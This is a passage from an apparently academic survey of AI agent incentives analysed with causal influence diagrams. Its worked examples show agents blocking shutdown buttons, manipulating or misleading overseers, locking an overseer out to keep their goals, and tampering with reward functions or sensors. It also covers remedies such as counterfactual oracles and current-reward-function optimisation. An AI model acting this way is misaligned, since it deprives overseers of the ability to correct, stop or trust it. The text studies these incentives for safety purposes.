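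The indifference methods avoid the theorems' conclusions in different ways. Thornley points out that utility indifference violates Option Set Independence. The utility an agent gets for shutting down depends on the utility it could have got by running, so adding a better way of running also makes shutdown more attractive. A causally indifferent agent acts as if it couldn't change the probability of the button being pressed, so it never treats itself as being in the situation the theorems describe.

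Thornley prefers to drop the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. The agent would have preferences only between lives of the same length, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this makes agents less useful. In its example, a small grid, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, which gives the agent enough time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but one trained on Thornley's principle chooses at random between the short game and the long one. The resulting loss has no upper limit, because the later coins can be made more and more valuable. Some of this loss is deliberate, since an agent that always chose the longer game would also have a reason to avoid shutdown.

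### Does the agent care why someone wants to stop it?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts Thornley's first theorem but argues that it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, and leaves out how the request can change that preference. Its example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would prefer to eat the thing, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does.

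A shutdown request could change the agent's preferences in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters may now prefer to stop. And an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will mind tampering after a request, which violates Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself.

To add the first of these to the button example, suppose the agent reads the overseer's intention before deciding, and the overseer wants to stop it only when carrying on would cause damage that lowers the agent's score by L points. When the overseer wants to stop it, the agent gets 9 − L points for blocking the button and 0 for leaving it alone. It therefore leaves the button alone if L is greater than 9. If L is 0, as in the original example, it blocks the button.

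The paper considers only existential catastrophes, which makes its argument stronger than it first appears. If the damage is a million points to the overseer and the agent gives it only a hundred-thousandth as much weight, L is still 10. An agent could therefore be far from perfectly aligned with human values and still leave its button alone. But it has to give the damage some weight and believe that the overseer is right about it.

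Thornley doubts that designers could confirm anything like this. An agent that stops blocking its button during training may have learned a general aversion to tampering, or only an aversion to the methods it was trained on. Even a general aversion might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity later. The paper replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have clearly told it to stop. It adds that Thornley hasn't shown agents will be like this. A causal diagram can't settle the disagreement, which depends on whether the agent's learned objective includes the damage.

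## When does an agent gain by influencing its overseer's commands?

An agent can gain by influencing people's commands when its score depends on those commands and its behaviour affects them. Commands include shutdown requests, but people also direct AI systems by approving plans or by clicking on some things and not others. These choices depend on what people believe and want, and a system that interacts with them may change both.

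### A recommender that changes its users

The content recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which scores a point for each click, chooses its posts using a model of the user's original opinions. Reading the posts may change those opinions, and the changed opinions affect what the user clicks on. The main chain of arrows is

$$\text{original opinions} \to \text{model} \to \text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}.$$

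Two more arrows run from the original opinions to the influenced opinions and from the posts to the clicks.

Suppose the user starts out calm, and the system can show ten calm posts or ten angry ones. The calm posts leave the user calm and get 5 clicks. The angry posts annoy the user and get 7 clicks. A user who stayed calm would click on only 4 of the angry posts, and a furious user would click on 8.

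The system shows the angry posts and gets 7 clicks. If the user's opinions then developed as they would have after calm posts, it would get only 4, so there is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the influenced opinions. Their value of control is 1, because the system could get 8 clicks if it could make the user furious directly. The original opinions also have a value of control of 1, since a user who was furious from the start would click 8 times. But there is no ICI on them, because the posts cannot change what the user thought before reading them.

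The two graphical tests give these results for the whole diagram:

| Variable | Admits value of control? | Admits an ICI? | Reason for the ICI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | No | The posts come too late to change them |
| Model of the opinions | Yes | No | The system reads the model before choosing posts |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | Posts → influenced opinions → clicks |
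| Clicks | Yes | Yes | Clicks are the utility |

The designers of a recommender system want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to polarise the user to get more clicks. *Agent Incentives* suggests that a recommender might do this because more emotional users are easier to predict.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Carey and colleagues point out that the incentive exists only if the posts influence the user's opinions and those opinions affect the score. Designers can do little about the first condition, but they choose the score. They can reward the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions, rather than the user's actual clicks.

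The score then depends on the posts and the model, but not on the influenced opinions. This removes the ICI on those opinions and their value of control. The system still has an ICI on the predicted clicks, so it gains by choosing posts that the original user would like. In the example, the model predicts 5 clicks for the calm posts and 4 for the angry ones, so the system shows the calm posts.

This works only if the prediction leaves out the effect of earlier posts. Suppose the designers train the model on records of people who read all ten angry posts in a row. These people became annoyed as they read, so the model predicts 7 clicks and the system goes back to showing angry posts. There is still no ICI on this user's influenced opinions, because the diagram has no arrow from them to the score. But Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in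 practice if another variable is a proxy for it. Here, the annoyance of past readers is a proxy for this user's annoyance.

One suggestion is to use a prediction model that treats posts as independent. Another is to train the model on people who each saw only one post. The second seems safer, because a model that treats posts as independent could still overestimate the appeal of each angry post if its training data came from readers who were already annoyed.

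Designers will also have to update the model eventually, because people's interests change for ordinary reasons. The updated model will reflect any effect the earlier posts had on the user. If the system's score includes clicks predicted after the update, the system can again gain by changing the user's opinions.

Even a successful redesign removes only the incentive, so the posts may still change people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call redesigns like this "path-specific objectives". They tested three versions on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The redesigned recommenders changed users' preferences less than an ordinary one did, with little loss of accuracy, but preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because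 they showed each user the same topics more often.

### Predictions that come true because people hear them

One proposal for using powerful AI safely is to build a system that only answers questions. Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show why this might limit the system's influence less than its designers hope. People act on the answers, and their actions can make an answer true or false.

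Suppose somebody asks an AI system whether a struggling company will go bankrupt within a week. The system scores 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The company has a 40% chance of going bankrupt, but this rises to 90% if people read a prediction of bankruptcy, because investors lose confidence.

| Answer | Does anyone read it? | Chance of bankruptcy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
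| "It will survive" | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "It will go bankrupt" | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "It will survive" | No | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "It will go bankrupt" | No | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If people read the system's answers, it does best by predicting bankruptcy, and the prediction will probably cause the bankruptcy. The diagram contains the path answer → state of the world → reward, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the state of the world. It has one in this example because its expected reward would fall from 0.8 to −0.2 if the prediction had no effect on the company.

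Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. After somebody submits a question, a biased coin determines what happens to the answer:

- In read mode, people read the answer, but the system's reward is 0 whether or not it is right.
- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine compares it with the answer and gives the system a reward of 1 or −1.

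Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each mode, and in neither mode does the system have both the ability and the incentive to influence the world. Read mode has no arrows into the reward, so the system can influence the world but gains nothing by doing so. In reward mode, the system would gain from influencing the world but can't, because there is no arrow from its answer to the world.

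To get useful answers in read mode, the designers also have to hide the mode from the system until it has answered. If the probability of reward mode is q, the expected reward is 0.2q for predicting survival and −0.2q for predicting bankruptcy. The system therefore predicts survival even if q is very small, so the designers can let people read almost all of its answers.

Separate diagrams are needed because the two arrows, from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward, are active in different modes. A single diagram with the coin as another variable would have to include both. The graphical test would then allow an ICI on the state of the world, although the actual system has none.

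The method has limitations. The oracle's answers describe what would happen if nobody read them, so if it forecasts a stock price, traders who act on the forecast may make it wrong. The method also needs questions whose answers people eventually learn, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the oracle's answers with. The oracle's reward must cover only the current question. If it also gained from later rewards, it could use an answer that people read to make later questions easier.

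### Obeying a command and inverting it

Suppose Carey and Everitt's chatbot, which can influence a user's request to stop before responding to it, tries to maximise the user's utility instead of conversation time. It can't observe this utility directly. Carrying on is worth 1 to half of the users and −1 to the other half, and stopping is worth 0 to everyone. Users normally request what is best for them, but request the opposite if the chatbot manipulates them.

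| | Obey the request | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Two policies are optimal. The chatbot can leave the user alone and obey, or it can manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what they request. In both cases it continues with exactly the users who benefit, so the expected utility is 1/2.

As in the shutdown diagram, the ICI on the request depends on how the chatbot responds to it. If the chatbot always obeys, it does best not to manipulate. Its expected utility would fall from 1/2 to −1/2 if it still didn't manipulate but the user's request were the one manipulation would have produced, so there is an ICI on the request. The incentive is to leave the request undistorted, because an obedient chatbot needs accurate requests to serve the user well.

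If the chatbot always does the opposite, there is also an ICI on the request, but it now favours distorting it.

Making the chatbot respond to requests is therefore not enough. *Agent Incentives* says that an agent has a response incentive on a variable when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable, and suggests that designers might want an agent to have one on a shutdown button. But once the chatbot has manipulated the user, its best response to a request is to do the opposite, so it has a response incentive even though it disobeys every request.

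The two optimal policies are equally good in the example, but the obedient one is much more robust. Carey and Everitt consider what happens if users come to care only about having their requests followed. Doing the opposite of what they ask then has an expected utility of −1, worse than the 0 from shutting the chatbot down.

The chatbot also has to know how its manipulation affects people. If manipulation works on a fraction r of users and has no effect on the rest, then manipulating and doing the opposite yields

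$$\tfrac{1}{2}r - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) = r - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Leaving users alone and obeying yields an average utility of 1/2, whatever r is. If manipulation has a side benefit of 0.1, a chatbot that believes r is above 0.9 will manipulate. If the chatbot is wrong and manipulation works on nobody, the average utility will be −0.4.

Carey and Everitt construct a similar case with three possible preferences. An agent that manipulates someone and corrects for the distortion gets more than 2/3 if it is right about how the manipulation works, but −2/3 if it is wrong. An agent that obeys without manipulating gets 2/3 either way. They use this case to criticise cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries to maximise a person's utility while learning about it from the person's behaviour.

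### The off-switch game

The same method works better when the agent can't distort what people say. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or tell a human about the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the plan is worth.

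Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is worth 4 | If the plan is worth −6 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The robot does best to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a rational human who knows the plan's worth never gives such a robot a reason to bypass the switch. Writing V for the plan's worth, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is

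$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[V \mid V>0]\,P(V>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-V \mid V<0]\,P(V<0)\,\}.$$

Here the two terms are 2 and 3. Waiting gains 2 over switching off, because the human lets good plans go ahead, and 3 over acting at once, because the human stops bad ones. The smaller number is the advantage over the next-best option, switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this advantage to the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the plan is worth carrying out.

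The human's decision helps only because it depends on the plan's worth. If she let plans through at random with probability p, waiting would yield −p, and the robot would do at least as well to switch itself off. It also matters how often she makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting yields

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-e)\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}e\cdot(-6) = 2 - 5e,$$

so it is worth waiting only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time.

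Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about V follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is the rate at which the probability that the human allows a plan rises with the plan's worth, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when her decisions depend more strongly on the plan's worth.

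A confident robot therefore has little reason to wait. If it is sure its plan is worth 4, it gets 4 by acting and only 4(1 − e) by waiting, so it bypasses the switch if there is any chance that the human will wrongly switch it off. Bypassing the switch may be the right choice for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, one of the paper's examples, but not if the robot is wrong about the plan. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. A robot with another source of information could also disable the switch, find out what the plan is worth and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation.

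*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that the plan's worth is a random choice by "Nature", which the human observes and the robot does not. This makes the game easy to draw as a causal influence diagram. Let V be the plan's worth, D the robot's decision, H what the human would choose if the robot consulted her, and U the utility. The arrows are V → H, V → U, H → U and D → U.

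The human's choice admits value of control. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting yields 1.5, while a robot that could correct her choices would get 2. But there is no ICI on her choice, because there is no arrow from D to H. The robot gains by consulting her and has no way to change what she would say. This depends on H being her judgement rather than the position of the switch, which the robot can affect by bypassing it.

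### Informing and misleading the human

Real overseers often have to rely on the system to tell them what a plan involves. Suppose the robot knows what its plan involves but not whether the human would like it, while she knows what she likes but not what the plan involves. The robot always waits for her decision, and chooses only what to send her:

- An accurate summary lets her tell good plans from bad ones.
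- A misleading summary makes every plan look good, so she allows them all.
- If the robot sends nothing, she stops the plan, because the average plan is worth −1.

Either summary takes some effort, which loses the robot 0.1 points. The robot's decision now affects what the human believes, which adds the path

$$D \to \text{human's beliefs} \to H \to U.$$

The graph therefore admits an ICI on her beliefs and on her choice. The robot's objective determines whether it uses this influence to inform or mislead her. The table compares a robot whose score is the plan's value to the human with one that scores 4 whenever the plan goes ahead.

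| What the robot sends | Average result for the human | Score for a robot that values the plan's worth | Score for a robot that values going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading summary | −1 | −1.1 | 3.9 |

The first robot informs the human and the second misleads her. Both have an ICI on her choice, because each would score −0.1 if it sent its preferred summary but she chose as if she had received nothing. An agent scored on its overseer's approval could likewise gain by explaining its work or by making bad work look good.

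Suppose the designers now use an indifference method to remove the incentive. They score each robot as if the human had allowed the plan, whatever she actually decides. The robots no longer have an ICI on her choice, and sending a summary only lowers a robot's score by 0.1 points, so both send nothing. The human stops every plan and gets 0, which is better than the −1 she got from the second robot but worse than the 2 she got from the first.

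Removing every instrumental control incentive on a command also removes the agent's reason to keep the overseer informed, unless the designers reward accurate information separately. Carey and Everitt identify this as a weakness of causal indifference.

They propose leaving the agent's objective in place but restricting how it can pursue it. Their algorithm chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet three constraints:

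- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them on average.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

Caution closes a loophole, since an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would stop it.

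Under these constraints, even the robot that values only going ahead would inform the human. It can't send the misleading summary, because she would then allow plans that are worth −1 on average, which violates vigilance. Of the remaining options, the accurate summary scores 1.9 and sending nothing scores 0. The robot still has an ICI on her choice, but it can use it only by giving her a good reason to say yes.

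The constraints don't require the robot to inform her. A robot that sends nothing also satisfies them, because she then stops every plan. Carey and Everitt prove only that an agent that meets the constraints gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. They also point out that such an agent could manipulate people about other things. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

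The larger difficulty is checking vigilance and caution, because both depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for commands. They suggest approximating vigilance by having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. The proof requires people to be vigilant with certainty, and none of these methods is likely to guarantee that.

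## When does an agent gain by changing its own reward function?

An agent gains by changing its reward function if the changed version will score its later actions. A reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and an agent that can act on the world may find a way to edit it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess agent that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. It then has no reason to play well and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

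### The reward function as a node

Most diagrams show the reward but leave the reward function implicit. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the function its own node at every time step, so that the agent's actions can affect it.

Suppose a robot packs crates for three steps. At step t, $A_t$ is its action, $S_t$ is the resulting state of the warehouse, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force and $R_t$ is the reward. The main arrows are

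$$A_t \to S_t \to R_t, \qquad \Theta_t \to R_t, \qquad A_t \to \Theta_{t+1}.$$

Each state also affects the next one, and each reward function carries over to the next step unless the robot or the overseer changes it.

The robot's first action can now affect the second reward along two paths. One, $A_1 \to S_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, runs through the warehouse, which is how the designers want the robot to earn its reward. The other, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, runs through the reward function. If we fix the robot's rule for its later actions, as in the shutdown diagram, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $\Theta_2$.

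Suppose a robot's reward function gives 5 points for each crate it packs, and the robot can pack one crate per step. Over three steps, packing earns 15 points. The robot can instead spend the first step rewriting the function to give 10 points per step whatever the robot does. It then earns nothing in the first step and 10 points in each of the other two, for a total of 20 without packing a crate. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the total reward it receives, so it rewrites the function.

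To check for the ICI, suppose the robot spent the first step on the rewrite but the function did not change. The robot would pack crates in the last two steps and earn 10 instead of 20.

Rewriting becomes more attractive as the job gets longer. Over n steps, honest work earns 5n and rewriting earns 10(n − 1), so rewriting earns more whenever n is greater than 2. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes that the mere prospect of tampering gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown and to hide its plans until nobody can stop it. Even in the three-step example, an overseer who restored the original function after the second step would reduce the robot's total from 20 to 15.

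An agent can influence its reward function without causing a problem. For example, a robot changes $\Theta_2$ when it asks the overseer to correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if the agent breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the reward function to be correct, for example by editing the code or misleading the person who trains it. The graph does not include those conditions, so somebody has to specify them separately.

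### Fooling the function instead of changing it

The robot could also corrupt the program's inputs without changing the program. Suppose the function counts crates in a camera image, and the robot spends the first step taping a photograph of two crates over the lens. The function still gives a reward of 5 per crate, but it now counts two crates in every image. The robot again receives rewards of 0, 10 and 10.

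The ICI is in a different place. Let $O_t$ be the image and $C_t$ the way the camera's view relates to the real warehouse. The reward now depends on $O_t$, and the path is

$$A_1 \to C_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the camera's relation to the warehouse, and on the image itself, even if the robot cannot reach the program.

If the robot steers by the same camera, taping over the lens also blinds the robot. Everitt and colleagues point out that this partly offsets the incentive to cover the lens, and that the offset disappears if the agent and the reward function use separate sensors. A designer who gave the reward function its own camera, perhaps thinking it more secure, would remove the robot's only reason to keep that camera's lens clear.

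### Scoring the future by the present function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met the rewriting problem in 2007 while designing "Gödel machines", agents that can change any part of their own code. The proposed solution was to let the agent judge predicted futures by the reward function it has now. At step k, it maximises

$$\sum_{t \ge k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t \ge k} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

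Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. When the robot chooses its first action, the arrows from $\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_3$ to the rewards disappear, and $\Theta_1$ scores all three steps. The robot can't change $\Theta_1$, because it was already in place before the robot acted.

Rewriting now yields 0 points under the original reward function. The robot packs nothing in the first step, and it packs nothing later because the new function rewards it for doing nothing.

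The photograph, by contrast, leaves the reward function unchanged. The original function still gives a reward of 20, because each later image shows two crates. One remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. The robot knows that it has taped over the lens and packed nothing, so it believes there are no crates.

| Robot's plan | Rewards as received | Original function, applied to images | Original function, applied to beliefs |
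|---|---|---|---|
| Pack crates | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Rewrite the function | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Basing reward on the robot's beliefs shifts some of the difficulty to the reward function, which has to interpret the robot's internal representation correctly. A robot that retrains the part of itself that forms beliefs might come to represent "no crates" the way it used to represent "two crates". Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest also using the current version of that part to score the future. They also consider a reward function that takes the robot's whole history of actions and observations as input. Such a function could reward the robot only if it has followed a procedure known to work, but designers who already had that procedure could simply program it in.

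Several proofs support the claim that an agent of this kind won't rewrite its objective. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows that an agent won't modify its utility function if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current standards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop the requirement of strict improvement and prove that, however the agent breaks ties, its later versions still choose actions that are optimal by the original function. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski's *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adapts the idea to ordinary training by having the agent learn from a new experience only if it predicts that doing so won't lower its score by its current standards.

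### The incentive to preserve the function

The robot no longer gains by rewriting its reward function, but there is still an ICI on it. The function in force at the second step determines what the robot does then, which creates the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_2 \to R_2.$$

If the robot packed a crate in the first step but its reward function then worked as if it had been rewritten, the robot would stop packing and score 5 instead of 15. The robot now has an incentive to keep the function as it is, which becomes a problem when the overseer wants to change it.

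Suppose the overseer plans to switch the robot's task from counting crates to sorting bottles after the first step. The robot can prevent this by locking the overseer out, but it loses 1 point for doing so. If it foresees the change and scores everything by its present function, which gives no points for bottles, it expects 5 points from allowing the replacement and 15 − 1 = 14 from preventing it. It therefore locks the overseer out. If the function were replaced despite the lockout, the robot would score only 4, so there is an ICI on the function here too.

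Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would generally try to preserve their goals for this reason. The robot only has to foresee that it will pack fewer crates if it sorts bottles to have a reason to stop the replacement. It would give up anything less than 10 points to do so, and more over a longer job.

The incentive disappears if the robot plans as if its reward function will not change. It then expects to pack crates in all three steps, for a total of 15 if it leaves the overseer alone and 14 if it locks the overseer out. It does nothing to prevent the replacement, and at the second step it adopts the new function and sorts bottles. In the diagram of what this robot maximises at the first step, $\Theta_1$ also governs the later actions, so there is no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$. No path leads from $\Theta_2$ to a reward the robot is maximising, so there is no ICI on $\Theta_2$.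 Everitt, Fox and colleagues list current-RF optimisation among the methods that remove ICIs, and this is the version for which that claim holds.

A standard agent maximises the rewards it actually receives, so whether it resists the overseer depends on how much reward the new task gives.

| | Present function, foresees the change | Present function, ignores the change | Standard agent, bottles pay 5 a step | Standard agent, bottles pay 2 a step |
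|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the replacement | 5 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Prevent it | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The standard agent allows the replacement if sorting bottles yields a reward of more than 4.5 per step and prevents it if sorting yields less. It favours whichever reward function is easier to satisfy, regardless of the task.

Everitt and colleagues compare the three agents in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent walks past, and the agent can change it directly by stepping on certain tiles. The standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. The agent that foresees changes to the function avoids both the user and the tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. Only the agent that ignores such changes lets the user correct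 the function, and it then collects diamonds.

### What each version gives up

An agent that keeps its reward function from being changed also prevents people from correcting it. Hudson lists three reasons why people might need to change an agent's goal: they specified it wrongly, the agent learned something other than what they specified, or they now want something else. In all three cases, the agent has the same incentive to stop the overseer from making the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also warn that if the designers meant the agent's first reward function to improve with experience, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

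An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no reason to protect it from accidents. Suppose there is no overseer, but a leaking pipe will destroy the computer that stores the reward function after the first step, and the robot will then stop working. Moving the computer prevents this but loses the robot 1 point. With the same payoffs as before, a robot that foresees the damage gets 14 by moving the computer and 5 by leaving it. A robot that ignores the damage expects 15 from leaving the computer, so it does not move it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between these designs depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

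The robot might also destroy its reward function as a side effect. Suppose the shortest route to the crates runs over the computer and saves the robot a point. A robot that ignores changes to the function expects 16 points from that route and 15 from going round, so it takes the shorter route and destroys the function, even though it has no ICI on it. Such an agent can also waste effort. In the grid, it may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds.

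Hudson's method rewards each action as if the agent had refused any update. It avoids much of this trade-off because it applies only to updates sent through designated channels. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting updates, leaving the overseer alone earns 15.1 and locking the overseer out earns 14.1, so the robot accepts the bottles. The leak isn't a designated channel, and the robot can't refuse it. Leaving the computer under the pipe earns 5.1 and moving it earns 14.1, so the robot moves the computer. This design seems clearly better than the other two, if training instils the new goal.

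All of these results also depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. The robot's reward function must be private, affecting the world only through the robot's own actions. If other people or machines can read it, the diagram gains the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_2 \to R_2$, and even a robot that ignores later changes to its plans might gain by editing the function to look more cooperative. The function must also score only the state of the world, not later versions of itself. For agents that foresee changes, it must also carry no information about what will happen next, since otherwise the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts. Everitt and colleagues think these assumptions would be easy to miss without the diagram, and acknowledge that many real situations will not fully satisfy them.

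### Reward functions learned from feedback

Designers often train a reward function on people's feedback instead of writing it themselves. If the agent is already acting while this happens, the feedback F lies between its decision and its reward:

$$A_1 \to F \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The graph then admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the feedback, and the agent may gain by steering the overseer towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

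*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who has learned to value banking, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has learned to value medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it gets more reward by asking the mother. Asking her is still better if it loses a point under both reward functions, because 9 is more than 1.

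The child may also score highest by not asking. In a grid version of the example, the child knows that both parents would say "doctor", but its objective gives the two careers equal weight until a parent says so. Heading straight for the banker's money therefore scores 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move), while asking the nearer parent and then becoming a doctor scores 0.7. The child goes for the money, which is worth −0.1 under the objective its parents would have given it.

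In both cases the answer determines the reward function, instead of merely informing the child about it. To put the learning process beyond the agent's influence, the designers must remove the arrow from the agent's history (its actions and what it has observed) to the reward function. The function should depend instead on some fact that the agent cannot change, such as what the parents really want. That fact also affects their answers:

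$$\text{answer} \leftarrow \text{what the parents want} \to \text{reward function}.$$

The parent's answer is now evidence about how much each career is worth. Asking a different parent may change what the child learns, but it doesn't change the worth of either career. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this uninfluenceable.

An agent can gain by changing its reward function even if it cannot shift that function on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a point for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the point when its opponent wins. Under either rule, a win for white earns the point half the time, so the average reward function is the same. But the agent gains by reversing the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A reader's comment on Armstrong's comparison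 of this work with the reward tampering paper suggests a parallel with treatment effects in statistics. The agent's choice changes the reward function in each individual case, even though its average effect is zero.

An agent can still have an ICI on the feedback when the process is uninfluenceable, since an early action may affect what the agent learns before it takes a later one. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Designers will usually welcome this, though it could lead an agent to interrogate people forcefully about what they want.

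Direct learning is one of the two main ways to build such a process. The agent treats people's true wishes as an unknown quantity and feedback as evidence about it. The designers have to specify how feedback relates to those wishes, because the agent never observes the wishes and can't learn the relation from data. If the designers specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

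The other way to remove the incentive is to have the agent maximise a counterfactual reward function. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it there. If it must instead maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on, writing its own achieves nothing. A more practical version uses the function that would have been there if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. However, the agent may then ignore a correction people make in response to what it actually did, because they wouldn't have made that correction under the safe policy.

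People's preferences also change for good reasons, which makes it harder to say what the agent should be unable to influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares several objectives for systems whose users' preferences change over time. Scoring the system by the user's preferences at each moment will probably give it a reason to influence those preferences, while scoring it by the user's initial preferences will probably lock them in. These problems resemble those of the robot that rewrites its function and the robot that refuses to sort bottles, respectively.

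Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to push the process in a direction the agent prefers. To rule this out, designers have to decide a great deal in advance, and they may decide wrongly. Everitt and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, an agent that takes future feedback into account but plans as if the learning process will never change. Such an agent can prepare for the overseer's next correction, and it has no reason to stop people from replacing the learning process if that process goes wrong.

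## How far does the answer depend on how the diagram is drawn?

Someone can apply the graphical tests correctly and still get a wrong answer if the diagram is wrong. Two people can also draw the same machine in different but reasonable ways and disagree about whether it has an instrumental control incentive (ICI).

### Arrows have to be causal

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut (D = 1) or not (D = 0), and taking it always switches off the log of the agent's activity. Let X be 1 when the log is off, so that X = D. The agent scores 2 with the shortcut and 0 without it. Two formulas fit these facts:

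$$U = X + D \qquad \text{or} \qquad U = 2D.$$

Under U = X + D, the agent gets one point for the shortcut and one for the log being off. Under U = 2D, it gets both points for the shortcut. *Agent Incentives* uses these formulas to show why the arrows in a diagram have to be causal. Whatever policy the agent follows, D, X and U take the same values in both cases, so nobody can tell the cases apart by watching the agent. But only U = X + D puts an arrow from X to U. If the agent took the shortcut and the log stayed on, it would score 1 under U = X + D and 2 under U = 2D. There is therefore an ICI on the log only under U = X + D.

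Somebody can find out which formula is right only by intervening, for example by switching the log back on during a shortcut and checking whether the score falls.

The direction of an arrow can matter just as much. Suppose that in the button example a memo always matches what the overseer wants, and the agent doesn't read it. The records look identical whether the overseer's wish determines the memo or the memo determines the wish. If the memo only records the wish (W → M), the agent would gain nothing by controlling it, so the memo's value of control is 0. If the memo is an order that the overseer follows (M → W), the agent could use it to call off every shutdown and would score 10 instead of 9, so its value of control is 1.

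Decision analysts could often use a weaker requirement. Under an older definition, a diagram counts as causal if everything the decision affects lies downstream of the decision. Both versions of the shortcut diagram meet this definition. Either would be enough to advise a client, because in both the shortcut is the best choice and the predicted score is 2. The versions differ only in what the agent gains through the log, which a client choosing D doesn't need to know.

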